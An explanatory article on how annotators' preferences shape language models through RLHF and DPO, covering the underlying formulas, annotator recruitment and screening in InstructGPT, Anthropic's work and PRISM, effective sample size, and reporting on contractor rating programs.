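# Preference risk in RLHF and DPO: how annotators' preferences reach deployed models

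## How preference training works

Preference training is the stage in building a language model at which developers tune it on judgements about which of several answers is better. By then the model has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet, so it knows a great deal and can continue almost any text, good or bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A developer may want the model to know of the misconception, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. Developers need a way to select the wanted behaviour from everything the model could produce. For most everyday questions nobody can write a rule for this, but people can usually pick the better of two answers.

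Annotators choose which model answers they prefer. They can be contractors, crowdworkers, ordinary users, clinicians or anyone else whose judgement of model answers is used in training. Developers use these choices to shape the model's behaviour, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), then release the model to people who had no part in the choices.

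Preference risk is the risk that a model takes on tastes, errors or values from its annotators that its users do not share or that harm those users. The term is not settled, and researchers have studied parts of the problem under other names. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) introduces "hidden context", meaning any information, such as the annotator's identity, that affects an annotator's judgement but never reaches the model that learns from it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) covers a narrower topic, how the working conditions of paid raters might shift their choices. It argues that such a bias is plausible and testable, but makes no finding about any particular deployed model. Preference risk includes both ideas and also depends on what users want or need. If that differs from what annotators prefer, the risk remains even when annotators are careful and consistent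 and training reproduces their choices exactly.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a developer is building a health assistant, and a test user says they have had a headache most days for a month, take ibuprofen every morning, and wonder whether to worry. The model drafts two answers. Answer A is four sentences long. It says that taking painkillers often can cause headaches, lists the warning signs that call for urgent care, and suggests seeing a doctor. Answer B is three warm paragraphs long. It offers sympathy, says most headaches are harmless, and recommends water and sleep, but doesn't mention the painkillers or the warning signs.

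An annotator reads answers A and B and chooses B, which seems kinder and more thorough. The developer stores a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, B marked as chosen, and A marked as rejected. In its simplest form, the record doesn't include the annotator's reason, any doubt they had, or whether they were a neurologist or a student. If several annotators judged the same two answers, the developer must also combine their judgements into one training signal, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this aggregation as a separate step between labelling and training.

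Training on the pair makes the model slightly more likely to give answers like B and slightly less likely to give answers like A. If enough of the stored pairs favoured long, soothing answers, the finished assistant will give one to someone who asks months later about dizziness after starting a new blood-pressure tablet, even though no annotator saw that question.

A single label has very little effect on a model, but a surprisingly small set of labels can have a large one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Labelers then preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Because the judges were mainly OpenAI's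 own labelers, the result is stronger evidence that the training matched those labelers' preferences than that it would suit anyone else. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

### The formulas

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. The resulting model already answers in roughly the right manner. It normally becomes the reference model, a fixed starting point, and later training penalizes drift away from it.

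Next, the developer needs a way to get from choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(x,y) - s(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers, $y \succ y'$ means that an annotator prefers $y$, and $P$ is the probability of that choice. The hidden score $s(x,y)$ is the value annotators are assumed to place on answer $y$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number $t$ to a value between 0 and 1, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choice. If B scores 2 and A scores 1, annotators choose B about 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters.

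The formula makes the strong assumption that each answer has one score, the same for all annotators, and that disagreement is due to chance. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators choose B. All 100 might lean slightly towards B, or 73 might choose B every time while the other 27, the nurses, choose A every time. The formula fits both situations equally well, with the same two scores.

Nobody can observe $s$, so the developer trains a reward model to estimate it. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises the following loss:

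$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{+}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

The loss $L(\phi)$ is the quantity that training reduces, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$. The dataset holds $N$ preference pairs, numbered by $i$. In each pair, $y_i^{+}$ is the chosen answer to the prompt $x_i$ and $y_i^{-}$ is the rejected one. The loss is averaged over all pairs, and the logarithm is the natural one. Reducing the loss trains the reward model to score chosen answers above rejected ones. If the model scores B one point above A, the loss on the headache pair is 0.31; if it scores B one point below A, the loss is 1.31. The loss doesn't measure medical accuracy, so scoring A higher because A is safer would still increase it.

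In RLHF the developer then trains the language model to earn high scores:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over answers that the model itself writes to them, so this step needs no new labels. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. Training maximizes the reward model's average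 score minus a penalty for this movement, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually do this with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that has the model write answers, scores them and adjusts the model in small steps.

Training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from, and because without the penalty the model may collapse into a few high-scoring formulas. A small beta, the weight on this penalty, lets preferences change the model more, while a large one keeps it near its starting point. A large beta protects users from an undesirable preference in the labels only if the reference model doesn't already have that preference. It may well have it, because annotators often write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning too.

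DPO gets to the same place by a shorter road. Rafailov and colleagues observed that, for the model that solves the RLHF objective exactly, an answer's reward can be read off from how much more likely the answer has become than it was under the reference model. What remains is a term that depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when one compares two answers. So they put the language model's own probabilities where the reward model's scores used to stand:

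$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log g_\theta(x_i,y_i^{+}) - \log g_\theta(x_i,y_i^{-})\big]\Big), \qquad g_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)$ is the loss for the language model itself. The ratio $g_\theta(x,y)$ is how many times more likely the answer $y$ is under the current model than under the reference model. The other symbols have the same meanings as before. Minimising the loss raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's, with the strongest effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

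An example shows the effect of beta. At the start, the trained model and the reference model are the same, so the ratio of their probabilities is 1 for both answers and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred answer, B, about 7.4 times more likely and A about 7.4 times less likely. With a beta of 0.5, the loss on the pair falls to 0.13, and further training can reduce it only slightly. With a beta of 0.1, it falls only to 0.51, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities.

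DPO omits the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning that uses it, but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, the reference model and beta. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that, under that assumption, the two methods aim at the same objective. Switching from RLHF to DPO therefore does not in itself address preference risk. It does make auditing less convenient, because an auditor can no longer feed test answers to a reward model to see which ones score highly, and must instead work out the implied reward from the probabilities of two language models.

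When no fine-tuned reference model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make one by training only on the answers annotators chose, so the annotators' choices shape both the reference model and the training that moves the new model away from it. Xia and colleagues warn that when preferences are nearly unanimous, the Bradley-Terry assumption can cause training to overfit the labels and the drift penalty to lose its effect. A narrow pool (annotators who are few, or alike in background, compared with the people the model will serve) seems likely to produce such one-sided labels.

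### Human labels among other signals in 2026

The large laboratories still collect human preferences as one of several inputs to training. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) that it uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It says that training after the text-prediction stage aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how the model should act. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data.

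OpenAI is less specific. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data from the company's own models, and data created by vendors and experienced professionals, but does not name preference labels. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using information from users, human trainers and researchers. Outsiders cannot tell from these disclosures how much weight the labels carry. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from an RLHF course, Lambert calls the link from preference data to model behaviour largely unaudited because the companies keep their pipelines closed.

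The most direct substitute for an annotator is an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores answers. AI judges are cheap, and their judgements can correlate well with aggregate human ones. But Xia and colleagues cite earlier findings that they favour longer answers, answers that come first, and answers from models similar to themselves. Adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels does not generally remove these biases. Xia and colleagues instead have people and the AI judge label the same small set of pairs, measure how much the training loss differs between the two sets of labels, and subtract that difference from the loss on the large AI-labelled set. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, this method performed nearly as well as training on human labels alone.

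Correcting AI labels takes far fewer human labels than labelling every pair by hand, so each human label matters more. If the human labels come from a narrow pool of annotators, the correction shifts the entire AI-labelled set towards that pool's preferences. Agreement among several AI judges is not a safeguard by itself either. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) proposes selecting training pairs by agreement among automated evaluators, but warns that this may amplify biases the evaluators share and recommends that people audit a sample.

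With written principles, people shape the labels earlier, by choosing the text that guides the judge. An AI judge can label pairs for harmlessness, for example, with a short text as its main guidance, but a principle such as "be reassuring without being misleading" leaves the judge to decide the headache case on its own. A rubric is more explicit because it lists separate criteria, such as accuracy and harmlessness, on which a person or an AI judge scores each answer. Someone still has to choose the criteria and their weights. A rubric with a criterion for warning signs would rank A first, while one that rewarded empathy and thoroughness would rank B first, and would do so for every similar question in the dataset. Grading criteria reflect such choices, and OpenAI lists its grading during reinforcement learning among the places where it improved the alignment of GPT-6 Astra.

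Human taste has the least influence when a program can check the result, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Programs can also build preference pairs. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters. The developer samples one answer with that instruction and one without, and code confirms which answer obeys. People still decide which tasks to include and what counts as a pass. The larger limit is that programs can't easily check much of what users want from an assistant, because it has no right answer, and Lambert describes preferences as what developers turn to in such cases. A program can check whether an answer to the headache question mentions a stiff neck and fever, but it cannot easily check whether the answer's tone would persuade a worried person to put off seeing a doctor.

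### What a label can carry

The annotator may have chosen B because of a value, a taste in style, or a mistake. An annotator acting on a value believes that a frightened person needs comfort first and a list of dangers later, and would defend that view on reflection. One acting on taste likes full paragraphs and a warm tone, and has no view about medicine. One who made a mistake did not know that painkillers can cause headaches, or did not notice that B left out the warning signs. The stored pair is identical in all three cases, so it has the same effect on the loss.

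Developers need to handle annotators' mistakes, tastes and values differently. They can reduce mistakes by using more knowledgeable annotators or allowing more time per item. They can limit the effect of taste by having annotators compare answers that match in length and tone, so that style cannot decide the choice. Neither remedy helps when annotators hold a value that users do not share. A more expert annotator may hold the same contested value with more confidence, and the developer still has to decide whose values should count.

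Researchers can partly separate wanted from unwanted influences on a reward model after the fact. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues divide what a preference dataset may teach into target features, the values that developers want, and spoiler features, which they do not want. They then use regression to estimate how strongly a reward model's scores depend on each. This can show that a reward model rewards an unwanted feature, but not where the feature came from, and annotators are not always the source. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins. It had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality option, and the habit spread, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman just dropped a big hint that GPT-6 is coming soon* (2026). This explanation traces the habit to a reward but leaves open whether annotators'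 preferences contributed.

A label may also be weak evidence of what an annotator prefers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They add that consistency checks cannot detect when annotators interpret a term differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer consistently and sincerely while judging different things. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that many comparisons do reflect stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. They expect problems with contested questions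 of value, and the choice between comfort and warning in the headache case is one of these.

Whether a label is a mistake depends partly on why the designers asked for it. Coyne separates three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, or have some authority to decide as representatives of the public. If the annotators are extending the designers' judgement, a designer who disagrees with the choice of B can overrule it. If they are supplying evidence on a medical fact, the designer should ask what they know about headaches. If they represent the public, overruling them whenever their values look like errors defeats the purpose of asking them.

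## Choosing the annotators

Whom a developer should hire as annotators depends on what it wants from their labels. Twelve annotators from one city could be a sensible choice for applying the company's own style guide to thousands of answers, where it matters little that they are alike. But they can't show what users in forty countries find offensive, however carefully they work. Coyne's three roles for annotators (extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, and deciding as representatives of the public) therefore lead to different advice on whom to hire, how to check their work and how to combine their answers.

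### What the labels are for

Designers who want annotators to extend their own judgement should hire people likely to choose as they would, and let go of those who often don't. They can test candidates against "gold" labels, which are answers the designers have settled themselves. Any remaining disagreement is noise around the designers' judgement, so a majority vote is usually enough to settle it. Coyne considers complaints about unrepresentative annotators misplaced in this case, since people chosen to judge as the designers do will tend to resemble them.

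When annotators are judging a question of fact, the developer may exclude people who lack the relevant knowledge. Agreement between annotators is a fair check because they are all trying to describe the same thing. Majority voting also has some mathematical support. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if independent judges are each right more often than not, a majority of them is right more often still, and its accuracy rises with the number of judges.

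Annotators usually need no special qualification to provide evidence about a community's views, but the pool has to resemble the community. If 60% of a country's adults find a joke offensive, about 60% of a good pool will too, so a developer who treats disagreement as a sign of careless work will throw out good data. The developer should also store the percentage rather than just the majority vote, which would make the pool look unanimous.

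When annotators have authority, their judgments count because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. No single annotator has this authority, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to accept their decisions. Testing them against the designers' labels would defeat the purpose, and how to combine their votes becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual default and is easiest to defend when people who lose on one question can win on another. A minority that loses every time may have a claim to extra weight.

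Coyne also distinguishes representative pools, which mirror the proportions of the population, from diverse pools, which include a wide range of people whatever their share. A developer needs a representative pool to estimate average opinion, but a diverse one to look for possible harms. The people an answer would hurt are often best placed to notice the harm, and a proportional pool of 100 would include only one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population.

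Developers get into trouble when they choose annotators for conflicting purposes. A company can't treat annotators as the public's representatives and also remove those who disagree with its staff, because the removals take away the independence that qualified the group to represent the public. If the company then presents the result as the public's choice, it appears to share responsibility for harms that were still under its own control. Annotators can more easily provide both evidence and authority. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because jurors are chosen at random.

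Coyne's main recommendation is to split the task and give each part its own pool of annotators. People with relevant knowledge should judge whether an answer about medication dosage is correct. The designers can decide on tone, perhaps using evidence of what customers like. A sample of the community should judge offensiveness, and representatives should decide whether the model should take a stance on a political controversy. In the headache example, one pool would judge whether the answer should mention painkillers and another would judge its warmth. This costs more, and someone must still decide how to weigh warmth against a missing warning. Even a pool that suits its purpose perfectly can carry preference risk if that purpose doesn't suit the users.

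### The small pools of 2022

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared these judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked this to help build a team that could cover many groups. The researchers then chose subjectively among the candidates who did well, with soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags and rankings and 6 out of 7 on the written replies.

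Coyne treats InstructGPT as a case of extension because the researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences. The labeling instructions complicate this reading, because the researchers also asked labelers to infer what each prompt's writer wanted, which is closer to evidence about users. Coyne says that designers who aim to follow an outside standard should choose annotators who are good at following it. By that test, labelers' agreement with OpenAI's researchers was only an indirect qualification, since the researchers weren't the customers either.

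The researchers kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. They trained new labelers, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. It is much easier to teach forty people than four thousand what a research team means by "harmful", and to answer their questions about awkward cases. A small trained pool may well be the best option when a developer wants one standard applied evenly or needs knowledge that few people have.

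Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors clearly didn't represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so most of the data could not show where contractors disagreed. They suggested that developers might want to give a minority group's preferences more weight for text that affects that group, which is hard to do if none of the annotators belong to it.

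*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic reached a similarly small core of annotators by a different route. The researchers invited US workers with the "Master" qualification on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed those 20, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and used the reviews to draw up a list of "select" workers. Recruits from Upwork brought the select group to around 30 people, whom the researchers contacted daily over Slack. A larger group of MTurk workers mainly tried to provoke harmful answers.

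The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this as using annotators for independent evidence, though the Slack discussions of hard cases introduced some of the researchers' own judgement. When the researchers later labelled a sample of comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That would be a poor result if the annotators were meant to extend the designers' judgement, but it is hard to interpret if they were meant to supply independent evidence, because the workers may have made mistakes or held different and equally reasonable views.

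Bai and colleagues also tried the general and international MTurk workforce and found the quality considerably lower. They based this on spot checks, not a systematic study, which is weak evidence for their decision to restrict MTurk recruitment to one country.

Other developers of that period published similar details. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gave survey results from 21 labelers, who were more likely to be white and American, and argued that labelers should include members of the groups a model will affect. Google's *LaMDA* (2022), about an early dialogue model, reported that its crowdworkers over-represented people aged 25 to 34 and might not reflect the model's users.

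OpenAI has published much less about its annotators since InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' own documents, details the hiring and demographics of InstructGPT's annotators but finds no further information for GPT-4 and later work. OpenAI's 2026 training summary doesn't mention preference labels either, so outsiders cannot tell from these documents how many people supplied preferences, where they live, how old they are or how the company screened them.

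The pool may have widened in the meantime. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on whose culture and values such training reflects, notes that by January 2024 OpenAI's users in 193 countries could give feedback, and describes this as a significant improvement in diversity. But the number of countries doesn't show which users give feedback, and those who volunteer a rating may differ from the many who never do.

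### Self-selected voters and PRISM

Public comparison sites have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, the best known of them, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site has far more voters than a contractor team has annotators, but they are people who enjoy comparing language models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe such sites as serving narrow communities and leaning towards coding and other practical tasks.

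PRISM studied what a broader pool of annotators would prefer. In late 2023 it recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, at £9 an hour. It sought samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, it set up 33 separate national studies, with quotas that kept the countries with the most active workers from dominating the sample.

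Each participant filled in a survey about their background, values and wishes for AI, then held up to six conversations with language models. Two were about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what a good answer was. The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models and, unlike ordinary preference pairs, links every rating to a pseudonymous profile.

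The published figures allow a rough comparison with the two pools from 2022:

| | InstructGPT labelers | Anthropic's select workers | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 19 of about 40 | 28 | 1,500 |
| Country | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17%, seven others | US | US 26%, UK 23%, 36 others |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 50% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 59% |
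| Language | Mostly English speakers | Not reported | 59% native English speakers |

The InstructGPT figures are for nationality, while the PRISM figures are for residence. The InstructGPT survey had 19 respondents, so 5% is one person. Even so, the table shows that each early pool was narrow in a different way. The InstructGPT team was more international than Anthropic's but younger and more highly educated.

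PRISM is broader than either but still far from representative of the world's users. About 65% of its participants are white, and 99% of its text is in English. No participants lived in India, China, Nigeria, Bangladesh or the Philippines at the time, and nearly all of its African residents lived in South Africa. All were crowdworkers who chose to take part. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge these limits under the heading of the "tyranny" of the English-speaking crowdworker. However, good alternatives are scarce. *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies how to tailor models to individuals, still uses PRISM and reports that few datasets have the features it needs.

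Most participants in the survey agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100 and fairly little spread. When asked whether it was important for a model to reflect their values, they averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides. A small pool of annotators could therefore represent everyone else much more safely on the importance of accuracy, fluency and helpfulness than on the importance of reflecting their values.

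Backgrounds also influenced which questions people asked. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did, and people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. So when annotators write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did, a narrow pool limits the topics in the dataset as well as the judgments on them. These tendencies were modest, and people from very different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. Across such clusters, people's preferences still differed even when the conversation was the same.

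Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a national sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how the whole sample had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the rest of the sample liked less. In the American sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than groups of 100 drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white participants did slightly better on the overall average than representative groups, but the models they picked left non-white participants worse off.

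Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of ranking first when a participant saw it beside three others. These simulations concern choosing between finished models, so they don't show how much the annotator pool changes a model during training. Experiments that train on separate demographic groups come later.

The model ranking from PRISM also differed from Chatbot Arena's. When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to both datasets, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models, such as the small zephyr-7b, did significantly better. A leaderboard position may therefore not carry over to other users and uses. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from PRISM's more varied participants, because the prompts differed too. PRISM's participants were asked to discuss values and controversial topics, while Chatbot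 Arena's users brought coding problems.

### How screening for agreement narrows a pool

Even a developer who recruits widely can lose much of the variety in annotators' views when screening them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, describes two standard tests, which measure how often annotators agree with each other and how often they agree with experts. Developers keep those who score well. This removes careless and uninformed people when the questions have a right answer, but on questions of taste or value it also removes people with an uncommon view.

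When applicants are screened by how often they agree with the researchers, a small difference in outlook can greatly change who is selected. In a hypothetical test of 100 comparisons, applicants need 75% agreement to pass. Of the applicants, 70% share the researchers' general outlook and agree with them on 78% of comparisons on average. The other 30% are equally careful but see some contested cases differently, and agree on 70% on average. About 80% of the first group will pass, but only about 16% of the second. Without anyone intending it, the second group's share falls from 30% of applicants to about 8% of the annotator pool.

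A pass mark of 75% is also strict by the researchers' own standards. Ouyang and colleagues report that in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a candidate who fell a few points short may have disagreed with the researchers no more often than the researchers disagreed with one another.

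How often the hired labelers agree with each other is a poor guide to whether screening has selected for particular judgments. OpenAI hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors without screening them, to see whether they liked the models too. The unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, and the screened ones 72.6%. Screening had selected people who were more alert to sensitive text and whose judgments were closer to the researchers', but a developer who looked only at the agreement rate within the team would not have noticed.

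Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two answers on those subjects was harder. Hiring on those scores would have favoured people who stick to easy topics. The researchers judged the scores a poor guide to quality and relied on reading the conversations instead.

A developer can keep most of the benefit of screening by testing candidates only on items with a defensible right answer. For example, a candidate who reads the two headache answers should notice that one leaves out the warning signs. The developer should not base the hiring decision on whether the candidate prefers the warmer answer, unless the job is to copy the designers' taste. Tests of whether people give the same answer twice, covered in the next section, are less likely to penalise unusual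 views because they compare each person's answers only with that person's earlier ones.

### How much 30,000 labels from 40 people are worth

Developers usually report the size of a preference dataset as a number of labels or prompts. These counts overstate how much they have learned about people's preferences, because labels from the same person tend to be similar. Someone who likes long answers will keep favouring them, so their five-hundredth label adds little information about whether people in general like long answers.

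Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of labels, $m$ is the number from each person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two labels from the same person. The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of independent labels that would give an equally precise average. The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If each label has variance $v$, the variance of the sum of one person's $m$ labels is $mv$ plus $\rho v$ for each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs. The total is $mv[1+(m-1)\rho]$, which is the variance for $m$ independent labels multiplied by the design effect.

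Suppose a dataset has 30,000 labels, and labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, a made-up but modest figure. If 40 people supply 750 labels each, the design effect is $1 + 749 \times 0.05 = 38.45$, so the dataset is equivalent to about 780 independent labels. If 1,000 people supply 30 labels each, the design effect is only 2.45, and the dataset is equivalent to about 12,200 independent labels.

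Asking the 40 people to label more pairs barely increases the effective sample size. As $m$ grows, it approaches the number of people divided by $\rho$, which is 800 here, so even a million labeled pairs would not raise it above 800. For a developer with a fixed budget for labels, the most effective way to learn more about average preferences is to spread the labels over more people.

The formula assumes that everyone supplies the same number of labels, that the correlation is the same for every person and every pair of labels, and that labels from different people are independent. It describes the precision of a simple average, such as how often people choose the longer answer, not the quality of a whole reward model. A reward model must also learn from many different prompts, so more labels from the same 40 people can still be useful for training it.

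Real pools break these assumptions, often in ways that lower the effective number of labels. Anthropic's early workers supplied very unequal shares. Suppose 1,000 people supply 30,000 labels, but 20 of them supply 80% and the rest share the remainder equally. Adjusted for unequal shares, the formula gives about 610 effective labels, fewer than the 40 people who worked equally provided. Giving less weight to each label from those 20 would recover much of the loss, but only if the developer has recorded who supplied each label. Shared chat rooms and discussions of hard cases also make different people's labels more alike, so the true effective number may be even lower.

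Adding annotators won't help if they all lean the same way. Suppose that 60% of the people on a platform prefer the longer answer, but only 50% of the model's users do. The developer's estimate will typically be within about 1.8 percentage points of 60% with 780 effective labels, and within about 0.4 points with 12,200. Both estimates will be about 10 points too high for the users, but the developer will be more confident in the second.

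Testing a reward model on other labelers from the same pool won't reveal a preference that the whole pool shares. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was about 72% on labelers whose data the models had trained on and about 70% on the held-out group. The small gap suggests that the models learned what the labelers had in common and not just the habits of individuals. But all five groups came through the same vendors and the same screening test, so any preference they shared would have raised the accuracy on every group.

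## Collecting the judgements

The same forty people can produce two quite different datasets if the developer changes the task. In the headache example, the annotator would choose B if asked which answer is kinder, but probably A if asked which answer a doctor would rather sign. A developer who stores only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one can't tell afterwards which question the annotator had in mind.

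### Project Lily

The most detailed recent account of this work is Cox's (2026) *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a 404 Media report based on leaked documents. According to the report, OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and judging the chatbot's replies. Contractors pick a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several of ChatGPT's answers. Some prompts come with a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may include where the user lives. According to an instruction guide, answers should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

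Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, describes some of the rules. Contractors look out for flattery, condescension, emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT may say it found information, but it may not talk as if it were a chef with favourite dishes, or claim to know what an experience feels like. The contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, so other teams presumably check it. One reviewer said the rules keep changing and often clash.

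Suppose the headache question went through this process. One contractor might summarise the request as "wants to know whether the headaches are serious", and another as "is worried and wants reassurance". The first summary favours answer A and the second favours B, before either contractor has thought about quality. The style rules would lower B's score if it included a sympathetic line such as "I know how frightening that is". But B's main fault is that it never mentions the painkillers, and because an omission is not an obvious mistake, a contractor who followed the guide could still give B a high score.

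In Coyne's terms, these contractors extend the designers' judgement on style but supply their own guess about what the user wants. The written summary records that guess, so OpenAI could check whether annotators who disagreed over two answers had understood the question differently. Revising the guide would cause a different problem, because ratings from before and after the revision would measure different things. A developer who pools them without dates will mistake the effect of the revision for disagreement among annotators.

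Cox says the ratings are meant to improve ChatGPT's responses, but it is not clear whether they train a reward model, supply preference pairs or only help OpenAI compare versions. Google has said that it uses its own raters' scores for measurement. In a Guardian article reposted as *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, the company says that the scores don't directly affect its models. Such scores can still matter a great deal if a company releases whichever version its raters score higher.

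### When a chatbot does the rating

About a week after the first report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor admitted doing so and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them. Another contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. The share caught can't be calculated from that description, and the number who escaped notice is unknown.

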